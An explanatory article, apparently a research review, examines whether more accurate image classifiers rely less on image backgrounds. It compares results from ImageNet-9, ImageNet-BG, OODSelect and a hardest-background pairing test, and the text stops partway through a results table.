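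Networks of nearly equal accuracy differed greatly in relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), a measure that allows for accuracy. ViT and DeiT are transformers with much the same design, and their base-sized versions score 99.6% and 99.7% on clean images. The DeiTs nevertheless had much lower RFS than the ViTs, which were trained on more photographs, with less artificial alteration. If a smaller gap only reflected higher accuracy, we would expect both to have about the same RFS. Noise is a limited stand-in for a mismatched background, though, because it hides evidence without supplying evidence for a wrong class.

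### Accuracy on the line

The second view also draws support from tests without cut-out objects. Researchers often test a model on ordinary data from the same source as its training data, and on shifted data from somewhere else, such as another hospital or another style of picture. In 2021, John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues reported that across many models the two scores rise together along a nearly straight line, a pattern they called accuracy on the line. *Agreement-on-the-Line*, by Baek, Jiang and colleagues, describes it as a strong linear correlation that holds on several benchmarks.

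The line is straight on the probit scale, not in plain percentages. In the definition that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, take from the 2021 work, there is a slope *a* and a small tolerance *ε* such that every model satisfies:

| probit(ordinary accuracy) − *a* × probit(shifted accuracy) | ≤ *ε*

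How well a set of models fits a line is measured after subtracting the average from each set of scores, so a shifted test can be harder than the ordinary one by a constant amount without worsening the fit.

ImageNet-9 fits this pattern well if Mixed-Same is treated as the ordinary test and Mixed-Rand as the shifted one. Across the five IN-9L networks, the correlation between the two probits is above 0.99, and each unit gained on Mixed-Same goes with a gain of about 1.08 units on Mixed-Rand. For the five ImageNet-trained networks, the correlation is 0.98 and the gain is about 1.19. A gain of exactly 1 would mean a fixed penalty, and a higher gain would mean that the penalty shrinks as accuracy rises. With five networks in each group, neither gain is reliably different from 1.

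If most shifted tests behave like this, the shrinking background gap may have little to do with backgrounds in particular. A network that improves on ordinary photographs would improve at a predictable rate on nearly everything else, including images with pasted objects. But a straight line doesn't show that the penalty is fixed, because the line can have any slope, and the first view and the second differ on what the slope is.

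Some researchers have drawn a stronger conclusion from such lines, that models seldom rely on cues that help on the ordinary test and hurt on the shifted one. Backgrounds are an obvious candidate. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that has seen cows mostly on pasture and camels mostly on sand, and so labels any animal on green grass a cow. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) explains that if a background goes with one class in the ordinary test and another in the shifted test, the models that use it most should do best on the first test and worst on the second, so the line should slope down. It usually slopes up, which may mean that the shifts in real tests are mild, or that the experimenters compared too narrow a range of models.

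### Two replies from 2025

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the leading test sets can't measure what people use them to measure. They derived the conditions that a shift must meet to reveal a model's reliance on a spurious cue, meaning one that is unstable across settings. Accuracy on the line disappears where these conditions hold, but they found that most of the leading test sets still show it. They recommend looking for natural upheavals, such as a pandemic, that break the usual correlations.

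This reasoning weakens one inference from ImageNet-9. The rise in accuracy on Mixed-Rand and Mixed-Next shows that better object recognition outweighs any harm the backgrounds do, but not that the harm has disappeared.

The second reply, by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, looks inside the tests. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of the shifted test on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse:

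1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data, with different architectures, starting weights and settings. The largest experiment used 4,200 models, and the architectures ran from AlexNet to ConvNeXt and vision transformers.
2. Record which models classify each shifted image correctly.
3. Choose a subset size, and use 60% of the models to find the subset of that size with the lowest possible correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the subset. Another 20% of the models serve to choose the best settings for the search.
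4. Measure the correlation again on the remaining 20% of models, which played no part in the search.

The last step matters because a search over thousands of images could easily find a pattern that was only noise, and such a pattern should disappear with new models.

The table shows one subset from each of six tests. The ordinary correlation uses the models' probit accuracies, while the rank correlation uses only their order, so a few unusual models affect it less.

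| Shifted test | Images in full test | Correlation on full test | Images in subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 71,433 | 0.85 | 50,000 | −0.83 | −0.87 |
| Online comments (text, not images) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
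| Wildlife camera at a new site | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,000 | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| Everyday objects from a new photo collection | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Sketches, after training on other styles | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

For chest X-rays, the models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on a subset containing 70% of the test images, even though the correlation over the full set was positive. Random subsets of the same size also showed a positive correlation. The hardest images don't explain the reversal. On small subsets of the images that most models got wrong, the correlation was close to zero because nearly every model failed. The reversal was weaker but still present when the search for the subset used one family of architectures and the final check used another.

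Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions. That holds for the X-rays and the comments, but the rank correlations in the last column are much less convincing for the other tests. They are positive for the tumour slides and the sketches, so a few unusual models may have produced the reversals there. The three tests closest to ImageNet in subject (wild animals, everyday objects and sketches) gave smaller subsets and weaker reversals than the X-rays.

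The cues that cause the reversals are also hard to identify. In the wildlife photographs, the excluded images tend to show well-centred bobcats in daylight, while the selected ones tend to show half-hidden animals or were taken in infrared. That difference could involve backgrounds, but also lighting or occlusion. The team asked vision-language models to describe what set the selected images apart, but the descriptions were too inconsistent to rely on. We would expect a spurious cue to produce a subset on which better models do worse, but finding such a subset doesn't identify the cue.

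Even so, the second reply shows a weakness in the argument from averages. Suppose a mismatched background does little harm in 80% of Mixed-Rand images and a lot in the other 20%. A better network might raise its accuracy from 70% to 90% on the first group while dropping from 40% to 30% on the second. Its overall accuracy would rise from 64% to 78%, and the background gap might well shrink, whether in points or in log-odds, even though the network had become more vulnerable to the most harmful backgrounds. Salaudeen and colleagues did not test on ImageNet-9, so it is not known whether Mixed-Rand contains a subset like this.

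## The view that reliance on backgrounds persists

According to this view, a more accurate classifier gets more evidence from backgrounds than a less accurate one. ImageNet backgrounds help predict the label, so a network that gets better at learning cues should also get better at learning this one. The background gap may shrink for a while as the network recognises objects more reliably, but it should remain above zero as long as backgrounds predict labels in the training data.

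There is good evidence that the training data matter in this way. Xiao and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet-9 photographs and another on Mixed-Rand composites, where the background carries no information about the label. The model trained on ordinary photographs scored 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, while the one trained on composites scored 71.3% and 71.5%. Training without useful backgrounds removed the gap between the two test sets and reduced accuracy on backgrounds alone from 40.5% to 14.6%, where guessing would get 11.1%.

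It is harder to show that the gap will stop shrinking in networks trained on ordinary photographs. The main evidence is that more accurate networks also tend to be more accurate on images that show only the background.

### Classifying photographs without the object

The earliest of these results comes from *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (Zhu, Xie and Yuille, 2016), which tested AlexNet on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with every bounding box blacked out. An ordinary AlexNet classified 58.2% of the original images correctly and 3.8% of the blacked-out ones, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. A second AlexNet, trained only on 289,031 blacked-out images, reached 14.4%.

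The backgrounds therefore contained much more information than the ordinary AlexNet used, so later networks could use more of it. How much more is hard to determine, because the second network had also been trained on images with black rectangles. It scored only 4.3% on whole photographs, although these contain the same backgrounds, so its 14.4% depended on images resembling its training data. The rectangles also reveal the rough size and proportions of the missing object.

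Zhu and colleagues also compared networks with people. They merged the 1,000 classes into 127 and asked volunteers who knew these classes to identify 256 pictures. People got 18.4% right from the background alone, while the background network got 41.7%. People did better from the object alone, getting 81.3% right against 75.3% for a network trained on cropped objects. The volunteers had no training on blacked-out photographs, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much people use backgrounds in ordinary life, but it does show that backgrounds contain a lot of information that people don't normally learn to use.

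On ImageNet-9, the background-only accuracy of the five ImageNet-trained networks ranges from 11.9% to 20.7% and has only a loose positive correlation (0.41) with ImageNet accuracy. Some of this background-only accuracy may come from the size of the tiled patch, since even the network trained on random backgrounds scored 14.6%.

The trend is clearer among the five networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on IN-9L. Background-only accuracy never falls from one network to the next more accurate one, and it rises from 41.5% for AlexNet to 45.7% for VGG16-BN. The background gap shrank from 22.0 to 13.0 points across the same networks, so the two trends can occur together.

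### Thirty-two networks and a white patch

At about the same time, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, tested a wider range of networks. They ran two tests on 32 networks, using 31,801 ImageNet validation images in which the object fills between 5% and 70% of the picture. In the first test, they covered the object with white. In the second, they kept the object and replaced the background with plain white or a texture.

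The table shows the first test for seven of the networks.

| Network | Accuracy on whole photographs | Accuracy with the object covered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.3% | 0.89% |
| MobileNet-v3 | 76.5% | 0.93% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.7% | 1.55% |
| WRN-50x2 | 81.7% | 2.28% |
| EfficientNet-b1 | 83.6% | 3.78% |
| ResNeXt-50, with extra training images | 84.6% | 3.75% |
| ResNeXt-101, with extra training images | 87.4% | 5.88% |

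Background-only accuracy is more than six times as high for the largest ResNeXt as for ResNet-18. The rise is five points, compared with 13 on whole photographs, but on the log-odds scale it is more than twice as large (1.94 against 0.88). Higher ImageNet accuracy may not be the reason for the two ResNeXts' scores, because such networks trained on up to about a billion extra images. But the rise doesn't depend on the ResNeXts, since EfficientNet-b1 already scores four times as high as ResNet-18.

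These scores may understate how useful backgrounds are. Sehwag and colleagues left out photographs with very small objects, such as ping-pong balls, because most networks still classified them correctly after the object was removed.

In the second test, the networks lost a lot of accuracy when the background changed, but the stronger ones lost less. Sehwag and colleagues concluded that stronger networks exploit backgrounds more and are also better at recognising objects without them. This agrees with the ImageNet-9 results, although a white background only removes helpful evidence and doesn't suggest a wrong class.

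Replacing backgrounds with textures lowered accuracy more than replacing them with plain white. On Caltech101, a smaller collection of photographs, accuracy was 94% on the originals, 85% on white backgrounds and 74% on textured ones. So some of the loss comes from what the new background adds to the picture, even when it isn't a recognisable scene.

### Objects left in the background

Some "background-only" photographs still contain an object that the annotator missed, such as one of several ants. Sehwag and colleagues therefore compared each network with ResNet-18 instead of relying on the scores alone, assuming that labelling errors affect all networks. But a stronger network is better at recognising a small or half-hidden ant, so leftover objects could produce a rising trend even if no network used the background.

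The rise is so large that leftover objects are less likely to explain all of it. If they were as easy to recognise as the boxed ones, ResNet-18's score would be about 85% of the largest ResNeXt's, as it is on whole photographs, but it is 15%. Leftover objects could explain the trend only if most were so small or incomplete that weak networks nearly always missed them. That is possible, since annotators are also more likely to miss such objects. The white patch could also contribute if it lowers weak networks' scores more than strong ones'.

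*Corner Cases* (2025), a study of how the size and position of objects affect ImageNet classifiers, concludes that few objects remain in the backgrounds. Its evidence is that ImageNet's boxes had an average overlap of 0.87 with those drawn by an object detector, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the overlap was below 0.8 for 139 of the 1,000 classes, and the scores in question are only between 1% and 6%, so errors in a few per cent of the photographs are enough to affect them meaningfully.

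Xiao and colleagues removed leftovers from their test set by hand, which makes their rising trend on IN-9L more trustworthy, although the test set is also much smaller. An inpainting network can instead fill the hole with plausible content and leave no obvious patch, but the backgrounds in *Corner Cases* still contained cues to the class after inpainting.

### Almost a million composites

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig measured background-only accuracy and the effect of mismatched backgrounds on the same 35 networks. They built their test in four steps:

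1. Remove the object from 1,137 ImageNet validation photographs by inpainting. The team chose each region by hand, repeated the inpainting where necessary and kept only results that passed a visual check.
2. Cut out 12,321 objects from 918 ImageNet classes.
3. Choose 260 of the backgrounds, ten from each of 26 groups such as sea, forest, road and table.
4. Paste up to four objects from every class onto each of these backgrounds, which gave 953,862 composites.

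They then ranked the composites by how unrelated the object was to the background. A classifier's final layer has a set of weights for each class, and classes that look alike tend to have similar weights. The team computed a distance between every pair of classes by comparing these weights in ten classifiers and averaging the results. The classes nearest to hen, for example, are other birds. A composite's distance is the one between the class of the pasted object and the class of the object originally in the background.

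Accuracy fell with distance in all 35 networks. It was 9 to 19 points lower for the 25 farthest classes than for the 25 nearest, with an average drop of 14.5 points. Both groups use pasted objects, so the comparison largely controls for the effect of cutting and pasting, much as Mixed-Same does. After adjusting for differences in difficulty among cut-outs and backgrounds, and for the object's size and position, the average drop was 9.9 points.

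These are averages over many scenes, and for 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy rose with distance. Nature scenes caused most of the large drops in accuracy, while with rooms, roads and other human settings, accuracy more often changed little or rose. The team suggests that nature scenes create stronger expectations about what belongs in them, but did not test this.

Six representative networks averaged 13.3% accuracy when shown only the background, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Across all 35 networks, about a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one, roughly nine times as many as expected by chance.

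The 13.3% score is far above those in the 2020 table, but this doesn't show that networks now use backgrounds more. One of the six networks is a ResNet-50, an older design than several in that table. Inpainted pictures have no white patch to disrupt a network's predictions, and Bersch and colleagues kept only the backgrounds that looked convincing. The inpainting network may also have filled some holes with hints of the missing object, which is why Xiao and colleagues avoided the technique.

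Comparisons between networks in the same test are more useful. Bersch and colleagues grouped their results by network family instead of ImageNet accuracy, but their appendix allows a rough check among the supervised convolutional networks. The ConvNeXts were among the best at classifying backgrounds alone, and the older ResNet and Inception networks scored lower. ConvNeXts are also generally more accurate on ImageNet, so background-only accuracy seems to rise with ImageNet accuracy here, but the evidence is weak because the families can also differ in training data.

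The fall with distance doesn't clearly follow ImageNet accuracy. The appendix repeats the ranking using one classifier's weights at a time. Averaged over rankings from other classifiers, the fall was 10.5 points for ResNet-50, 10.9 for ResNet-101 and 11.9 for EfficientNet-B3. ResNet-101 and EfficientNet-B3 are usually more accurate than ResNet-50, so if anything the fall grows slightly with accuracy. But three networks are too few to establish a trend, and the group averages suggest the opposite. On the main ranking, the average fall was 17.2 points for six ResNets and EfficientNets that weren't used to build it, and 13.3 for 21 other networks, which included the ConvNeXts but also many transformers.

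### Using a background and being misled by it

The argument for a lasting gap moves from background-only accuracy to the background gap, but the two depend on different conditions:

- A background-only answer is right when the background favours the correct class over every other class.
- A mismatched background causes an error when it favours a wrong class more strongly than the object favours the correct one.

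The strength of the evidence from the object matters only in the second condition, so the stronger network in the example of the dog on water could get more evidence from the water and still be harder to mislead.

The same can happen across a test set. Suppose the backgrounds in 100 composites each favour a wrong class by 10 to 1, and the network gets 20 of them wrong because the object favours the correct class by less than this. After better training, the backgrounds favour the wrong class by 30 to 1, but the objects favour the correct class by more than 30 to 1 in all but five composites, where the object is half hidden. The network now makes only five errors.

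Whether the gap then settles above zero depends on those five composites. If future classifiers can extract enough evidence from a half-hidden object, the gap may close even though background-only accuracy keeps rising. Otherwise, the gap will remain until something reduces the weight classifiers give to the background. We can't predict which will happen from a rise in background-only accuracy.

*ImageNet-Hard* (2023), a study of how zooming affects classification, gives a low estimate of how many photographs can't be classified without their backgrounds. With the best zoom for each picture, 45.2% of ImageNet images could be classified correctly from the background alone, but only about 3% required the background. The 3% figure comes from a small transformer whose accuracy could reach 98.75% with whole images and 95.5% with the backgrounds masked. Choosing the best zoom requires the right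 answer, which a classifier doesn't have in normal use. The true share of photographs that need their backgrounds is therefore probably higher than 3%, and the share that networks can classify from the background in one attempt is much lower than 45%.

Xiao and colleagues gave a much higher estimate, about 35%, for the share of photographs whose backgrounds were needed by the ResNet-50 they trained on ordinary ImageNet-9 photographs. They counted a photograph as needing its background if the network classified the original correctly but failed on the Mixed-Rand version. This also counts failures caused by cutting and pasting. The network scored 86.0% on Original, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, so more than a third of the drop in accuracy from Original to Mixed-Rand was already present on Mixed-Same, where the background still matched the broad class.

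### Backgrounds chosen to mislead

A randomly chosen background may not mislead a network, so some tests search for backgrounds that do. Xiao and colleagues found that for 87.5% of the objects in their test set, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. A single background from an insect photograph made the network classify up to 52% of the other objects as insects. With so many backgrounds to choose from, a search will find some that mislead the network for unusual reasons. The result also doesn't show whether more accurate networks are harder to mislead.

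Li ran a more limited search over many more networks. He first used half of his 40 classifiers to find the hardest way of pairing eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background, including trucks on the sea and airplanes on buildings. He then tested the other half on new photographs, leaving out classifiers that pasting alone affected too much. The remaining 14 averaged 50.3% accuracy with random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest one.

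All 14 classifiers lost accuracy, although for three the loss was within the margin of error. Those with the lowest ImageNet accuracy tended to lose the most, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between accuracy and loss. This is the opposite of the trend in background-only accuracy, and it comes from a test in which the object is always visible. More accurate networks seem to be better at using backgrounds and less easily misled by them, at least when the loss is measured in percentage points.

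Most of the loss Li measured came from two pairings, trucks with the sea and airplanes with buildings, and rarity doesn't fully explain it. In his source collection, only 2% of the photographs with trucks also show the sea, but 37% of those with airplanes also show a building. A background can evidently mislead a network even when it often appears with the object. In Li's composites, though, the building fills nearly the whole background, which would be unusual in a real photograph of an airplane.

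Bersch and colleagues studied how such errors arise in a transformer, ViT-B/16, which divides each image into 196 patches. They decoded which class each patch indicated at the final layer. In 14.1% of the composites they analysed, the network detected the object, with at least 20 patches indicating the correct class, but other evidence outweighed it and the network's answer was wrong. The correct class was still among its top five answers in 98.7% of these cases.

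However, these near misses account for little of the fall in accuracy as backgrounds become less related to the object. In most of the additional errors, few patches favoured the correct class at all. An unrelated background may therefore also prevent a network from recognising the object. If so, the calculation above, which adds up separate evidence from the object and the background, is too simple.

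### Real photographs without the object

Covering objects or pasting in backgrounds makes pictures unnatural. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) instead collected real photographs that contain a misleading cue but not the object that usually goes with it. Their test set has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues, showing, for example, bird feeders without hummingbirds or eucalyptus without koalas.

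A photo of a feeder with no bird is a stricter test than a photo in which a white patch covers the hummingbird. "Hummingbird" is a sensible guess when there may well be one behind the patch, but it is a mistake when the whole feeder is visible and there is no bird. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the classifiers still answered "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees.

Neuhaus and colleagues scored each network by how well it separated these photographs from real examples of the class. For hummingbirds, the score is the chance that the network gives a real hummingbird photograph a higher probability of "hummingbird" than a photograph with only the cue. They averaged the scores over the 100 cues. Perfect separation would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5.

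No network in the main comparison reached a score of 1. Among the non-robust networks trained only on ImageNet, VOLO-D5, a transformer with 87.1% ImageNet accuracy, scored 0.88, and a large ConvNeXt with 84.8% accuracy scored 0.80. EVA, a very large transformer trained on much more data, with 89.8% accuracy, scored 0.92. So networks near the top of the accuracy range still respond to these cues when the object is absent.

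The scores probably exaggerate the problem. A photograph entered the test set only if at least two of four chosen classifiers had already misclassified it. One of the four was a ConvNeXt, which may have put other ConvNeXts at a disadvantage. Some of the cues, such as the graffiti that networks associate with freight cars, are also not backgrounds in the usual sense.

The same large ConvNeXt scored 0.91 after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with about 21,000 classes. That dataset has separate classes for bird feeder, flag and eucalyptus, so a feeder is no longer just a sign of a hummingbird. The extra training reduced the network's reliance on such cues, but some classes, including flagpole and bookshop, remained strongly affected.

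## Whether the gap keeps shrinking among the most accurate classifiers

The three views imply different accuracy losses from mismatched backgrounds among the most accurate classifiers. If classifiers rely less on backgrounds as they improve, the loss should keep shrinking in both percentage points and log-odds. If the smaller gap only reflects higher accuracy, the loss should shrink in percentage points but stay about the same in log-odds. If reliance persists, the loss in percentage points should stop shrinking somewhere above zero.

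The 2020 results on ImageNet-9 can't show whether the gap keeps shrinking among the most accurate classifiers, because the most accurate ImageNet-trained network in that test has an ImageNet accuracy of 80.0%. Piekarek and Szyc later tested networks with accuracies of up to about 85%, and Li tested classifiers with accuracies of up to 88.9%. Piekarek and Szyc's test measures the total loss, and Li's measures how much worse classifiers do on badly chosen backgrounds than on random ones, so neither measures the background gap.

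### Objects on new scenes in ImageNet-BG

Piekarek and Szyc built their test set, ImageNet-BG, from ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with masks that mark the pixels of each object. They cut out the objects and placed them on two kinds of background:

- real backgrounds, from a collection of scene photographs called SUN397 and a collection of textures
- plain backgrounds, which were white, black or random noise

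Including the unaltered photographs, the dataset has 434,121 images. It keeps ImageNet's narrow classes, so a network has to recognise a dog's breed, for example. A network's accuracy on the unaltered photographs is therefore close to its ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

Some objects are hard to recognise once they have been cut out, such as a seat belt, which looks like any other strap without the car around it. Annotators therefore rated every class on the detail, cropping, size and distinctiveness of its cut-outs, and gave it an overall score from no stars (bad) to four stars (very good). Maypoles and neck braces each got one star. Averaged over all the networks, accuracy on maypoles fell from 98.4% in the original photographs to 10.2% for cut-outs on real backgrounds, and accuracy on neck braces fell from 73.7% to 0.4%. Losses this large may occur because the cut-outs are unrecognisable,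 not because the networks rely more on backgrounds than on objects.

The table shows the ten convolutional networks, with all classes included. The log-odds and the last two columns are recalculations from the published accuracies.

| Network | Unaltered | Plain backgrounds | Real backgrounds | Total loss on real backgrounds | Total loss in log-odds | Extra loss, real over plain | Extra loss in log-odds |
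|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 58.1% | 37.9% | 32.7% | 25.4 | 1.05 | 5.2 | 0.23 |
| ShuffleNet V2 | 74.5% | 62.9% | 57.7% | 16.8 | 0.76 | 5.2 | 0.22 |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.8% | 60.9% | 51.5% | 24.3 | 1.08 | 9.4 | 0.38 |
| VGG-19 | 76.3% | 65.1% | 60.2% | 16.1 | 0.76 | 4.9 | 0.21 |
| RegNetY-800MF | 78.5% | 65.0% | 59.2% | 19.3 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 0.25 |
| Inception V3 | 79.0% | 67.0% | 63.7% | 15.3 | 0.76 | 3.3 | 0.15 |
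| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 69.5% | 66.4% | 14.2 | 0.74 | 3.1 | 0.14 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 82.8% | 73.4% | 68.4% | 14.4 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 0.24 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 84.3% | 76.2% | 72.3% | 12.0 | 0.72 | 3.9 | 0.20 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 79.5% | 75.3% | 9.5 | 0.60 | 4.2 | 0.24 |

Excluding the small networks (ShuffleNet, MobileNetV3 and RegNetY-800MF), the total loss falls in two steps with a nearly flat stretch between them. From AlexNet to VGG-19, it falls by 9.3 points, or about half a point for each extra point of accuracy. From VGG-19 to EfficientNet-B3, accuracy rises by another 6.5 points, but the loss falls by only 1.7. Without the newer networks, the loss might have appeared to level off at around 14 points.

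After the flat stretch, the gap falls again, to 12.0 points for EfficientNetV2-M and 9.5 for ConvNeXt-L. Two of the three transformers in the test have similar accuracies to these networks and also have small gaps, 12.9 points for SwinV2-B and 11.7 for MaxViT-T. All four networks with accuracies above 83% have smaller gaps than any of the nine networks below 83%.

The small networks don't fit this pattern well. MobileNetV3 is almost 18 points more accurate than AlexNet on unaltered photographs but loses nearly as much as AlexNet does. Its loss is also 8.2 points larger than VGG-19's, though the two networks are about equally accurate, so something besides accuracy must contribute to the size of the loss.

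### How much of the fall is due to accuracy

Measured in log-odds, the losses of VGG-19, Inception V3, ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-B3 all lie between 0.74 and 0.80, with no downward trend. The small decline in their losses in percentage points is about what we would expect if changing the background lowered each classifier's log-odds by the same amount, as the second view predicts.

The later fall is also mostly consistent with a fixed penalty. EfficientNetV2-M loses 0.72 in log-odds, and the two transformers, SwinV2-B and MaxViT-T, lose 0.74 and 0.71, only slightly less than VGG-19's 0.76. ConvNeXt-L is the exception, at 0.60. With VGG-19's penalty it would lose 12.4 points, but it loses only 9.5. Higher accuracy accounts for 3.7 points of the 6.6-point difference between the two networks' losses, and something else must account for the other 2.9. This is evidence for the first view, but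 it comes from a single network.

Across all ten convolutional networks, the rank correlation between accuracy and total loss is −0.93 in points and about −0.7 in log-odds. More accurate networks therefore still tend to lose less in log-odds, but much of that trend comes from AlexNet, MobileNetV3 and ConvNeXt-L.

### Scenes compared with plain backgrounds

Comparing real backgrounds with plain ones comes closer to isolating the harm from a misleading scene than the total loss does, because both sets of images use the same cut-outs without their original backgrounds.

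This extra loss hasn't clearly shrunk. It is between 3 and 6 points for every convolutional network except MobileNetV3. For ConvNeXt-L it is 4.2 points, slightly less than for VGG-19 but more than for ResNet-152. In log-odds, it is 0.23 for AlexNet and 0.24 for ConvNeXt-L, so nearly all of the improvement between those two comes from better performance on objects against plain backgrounds rather than from being less affected by scenes.

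The extra loss from real backgrounds is stable in both points and log-odds, which does not fit the view that reliance is falling. The stability in points fits the view that reliance persists, and the stability in log-odds fits the view that a mismatched background imposes a constant penalty. AlexNet's results also agree with those on ImageNet-9, where its background gap in log-odds was about the same as VGG16-BN's. On ImageNet-BG, AlexNet's total loss in log-odds is clearly larger than VGG-19's (1.05 against 0.76), but its extra loss from real backgrounds is not (0.23 against 0.21).

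However, the comparison may understate how much scenes affect AlexNet. AlexNet misclassifies many cut-outs even on plain backgrounds, and a scene can't add to those errors. If these are the same objects that a scene would have made it misclassify, the extra loss is an underestimate. ConvNeXt-L recognises many more objects on plain backgrounds, so it has more correct answers to lose. The log-odds scale allows for a difference in overall accuracy, but not for the possibility that AlexNet already misclassifies the objects most affected by scenes.

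### Leaving out the poor cut-outs

The average over all classes includes the maypoles and seat belts. With only the four-star classes, the losses are much smaller, but the pattern is similar:

| Network | Total loss, all classes | Total loss, four-star classes | Four-star loss in log-odds | Four-star loss on plain backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.4 | 22.4 | 0.91 | 14.3 |
| VGG-19 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 0.58 | 5.9 |
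| ResNet-152 | 14.2 | 9.3 | 0.58 | 6.1 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 14.4 | 9.2 | 0.63 | 4.6 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 12.0 | 7.8 | 0.56 | 4.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 9.5 | 4.9 | 0.38 | 1.6 |

ConvNeXt-L stands out more here than it does with all classes. It loses only 1.6 points on plain backgrounds, so it hardly needs the original scene to recognise a clear cut-out. It loses another 3.4 points on real backgrounds, which is about two thirds of its total loss, compared with about a third for AlexNet.

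The gap may persist. As networks get better at recognising isolated objects, the loss from missing context nearly disappears, and most of the remaining loss comes from misleading or distracting scenes. On the four-star classes, the extra loss from real backgrounds falls from 8.0 points for AlexNet to 3.4 for ConvNeXt-L, but in log-odds it is almost the same for VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-L, at about 0.25.

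How the backgrounds are chosen matters little. Piekarek and Szyc selected real backgrounds in three ways, and ConvNeXt-L lost 6.1, 6.1 and 7.0 points on the three- and four-star classes. The average of these losses is the 6.4% decline they report in their abstract, where they call ConvNeXt-L the most robust network they tested.

The change in accuracy also varied widely between classes. ResNet-152, ConvNeXt-L and MaxViT-T each lost 86.7 points on maypoles, so the newer designs were no better on this class than the older one. For some other classes, accuracy rose when the background changed. On real backgrounds, it went from 62.2% to 80.1% for loudspeakers and from 71.4% to 83.0% for tractors. One likely reason is that the original photographs contain other objects that the network classifies instead, and cutting out the labelled object removes them. These gains offset some of the losses,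 so many answers can change even when the total loss is small.

### The hardest backgrounds for 40 classifiers

Li tested more classifiers, including several with higher ImageNet accuracy than any network in ImageNet-BG. His main question was whether backgrounds that are hard for some classifiers are also hard for others, but his results also show how the harm varies with ImageNet accuracy. The test works as follows:

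1. Cut out 100 objects of each of eight kinds (car, bus, dog, truck, cat, airplane, horse and train) from photographs in COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Take 100 pieces of background of each of eight kinds (sky, tree, concrete wall, grass, snow, sea, building and clouds).
2. Paste every kind of object onto every kind of background. This gives 64 combinations and 6,400 composites.
3. Divide 40 classifiers into two halves with a similar mix of ImageNet accuracies.
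4. Use the first half to choose the hardest pairing. A pairing gives each kind of object its own kind of background, and there are 40,320 ways to do this. The hardest pairing is the one on which the first half is least accurate.
5. Test the second half on the hardest pairing and on 200 random pairings, using 1,600 new photographs.

The hardest pairing, for example, puts trucks on the sea and cats on grass, while a random pairing might put trucks on grass and cats on the sea. Every pairing uses the same objects and backgrounds equally often, so any difference in accuracy must come from how they are paired. A classifier that ignored backgrounds should be about equally accurate on every pairing.

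The drop from random pairings to the hardest one measures how sensitive a classifier is to what the background shows. It is not the background gap, because most random backgrounds are already mismatched. A classifier that lost 20 points on every mismatched background, regardless of what the background showed, would have no drop on this test.

To check for pasting effects, Li pasted the 800 objects back onto their own surroundings and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than eight. On the new photographs, 14 of the 20 classifiers in the second half passed. The check measures only the net change, so one version of ResNet-50 passed with five more correct answers even though 11 of its right answers had become wrong and 16 of its wrong answers had become right.

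Four of the six excluded classifiers were left out because pasting improved their scores. The six had drops of 5.4 to 9.9 points, and including them would raise the mean drop only from 6.6 to 6.9 points.

### Smaller drops for more accurate classifiers

For the 14 classifiers that passed the check, the mean drop on the new photographs was 6.6 points, with a 90% interval from Li of 4.2 to 8.8 points. The mean drop on the original photographs was 7.4 points, but the search for the hardest pairing had used the same photographs, which tends to exaggerate the drop, so Li bases his conclusion on the new ones. On a third set of photographs, the mean drop for all 20 classifiers was 7.1 points.

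The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and drop was −0.80 on the new photographs. On the original photographs, it was −0.91 for the 18 classifiers that passed the check. Both correlations are strong, but Li decided to calculate them after seeing the results, so they are weaker evidence than the tests he planned in advance.

The next table covers the 14 classifiers on the new photographs. Its baseline is average accuracy over all 64 combinations instead of accuracy on the random pairings, which makes each drop slightly smaller. The last column is a recalculation.

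| Classifier | Training data beyond ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy | All combinations | Hardest pairing | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | No | 67.6% | 31.2% | 23.2% | 8.0 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16 | No | 73.4% | 49.6% | 38.5% | 11.1 | 0.45 |
| MnasNet | No | 74.7% | 40.5% | 31.4% | 9.1 | 0.40 |
| DenseNet-121 | No | 75.6% | 45.5% | 37.0% | 8.5 | 0.35 |
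| LeViT-128S | No | 76.5% | 47.2% | 37.9% | 9.3 | 0.38 |
| FBNetV3-D | No | 78.7% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 6.3 | 0.26 |
| Antialiased ResNet-50 | No | 80.6% | 48.6% | 41.9% | 6.7 | 0.27 |
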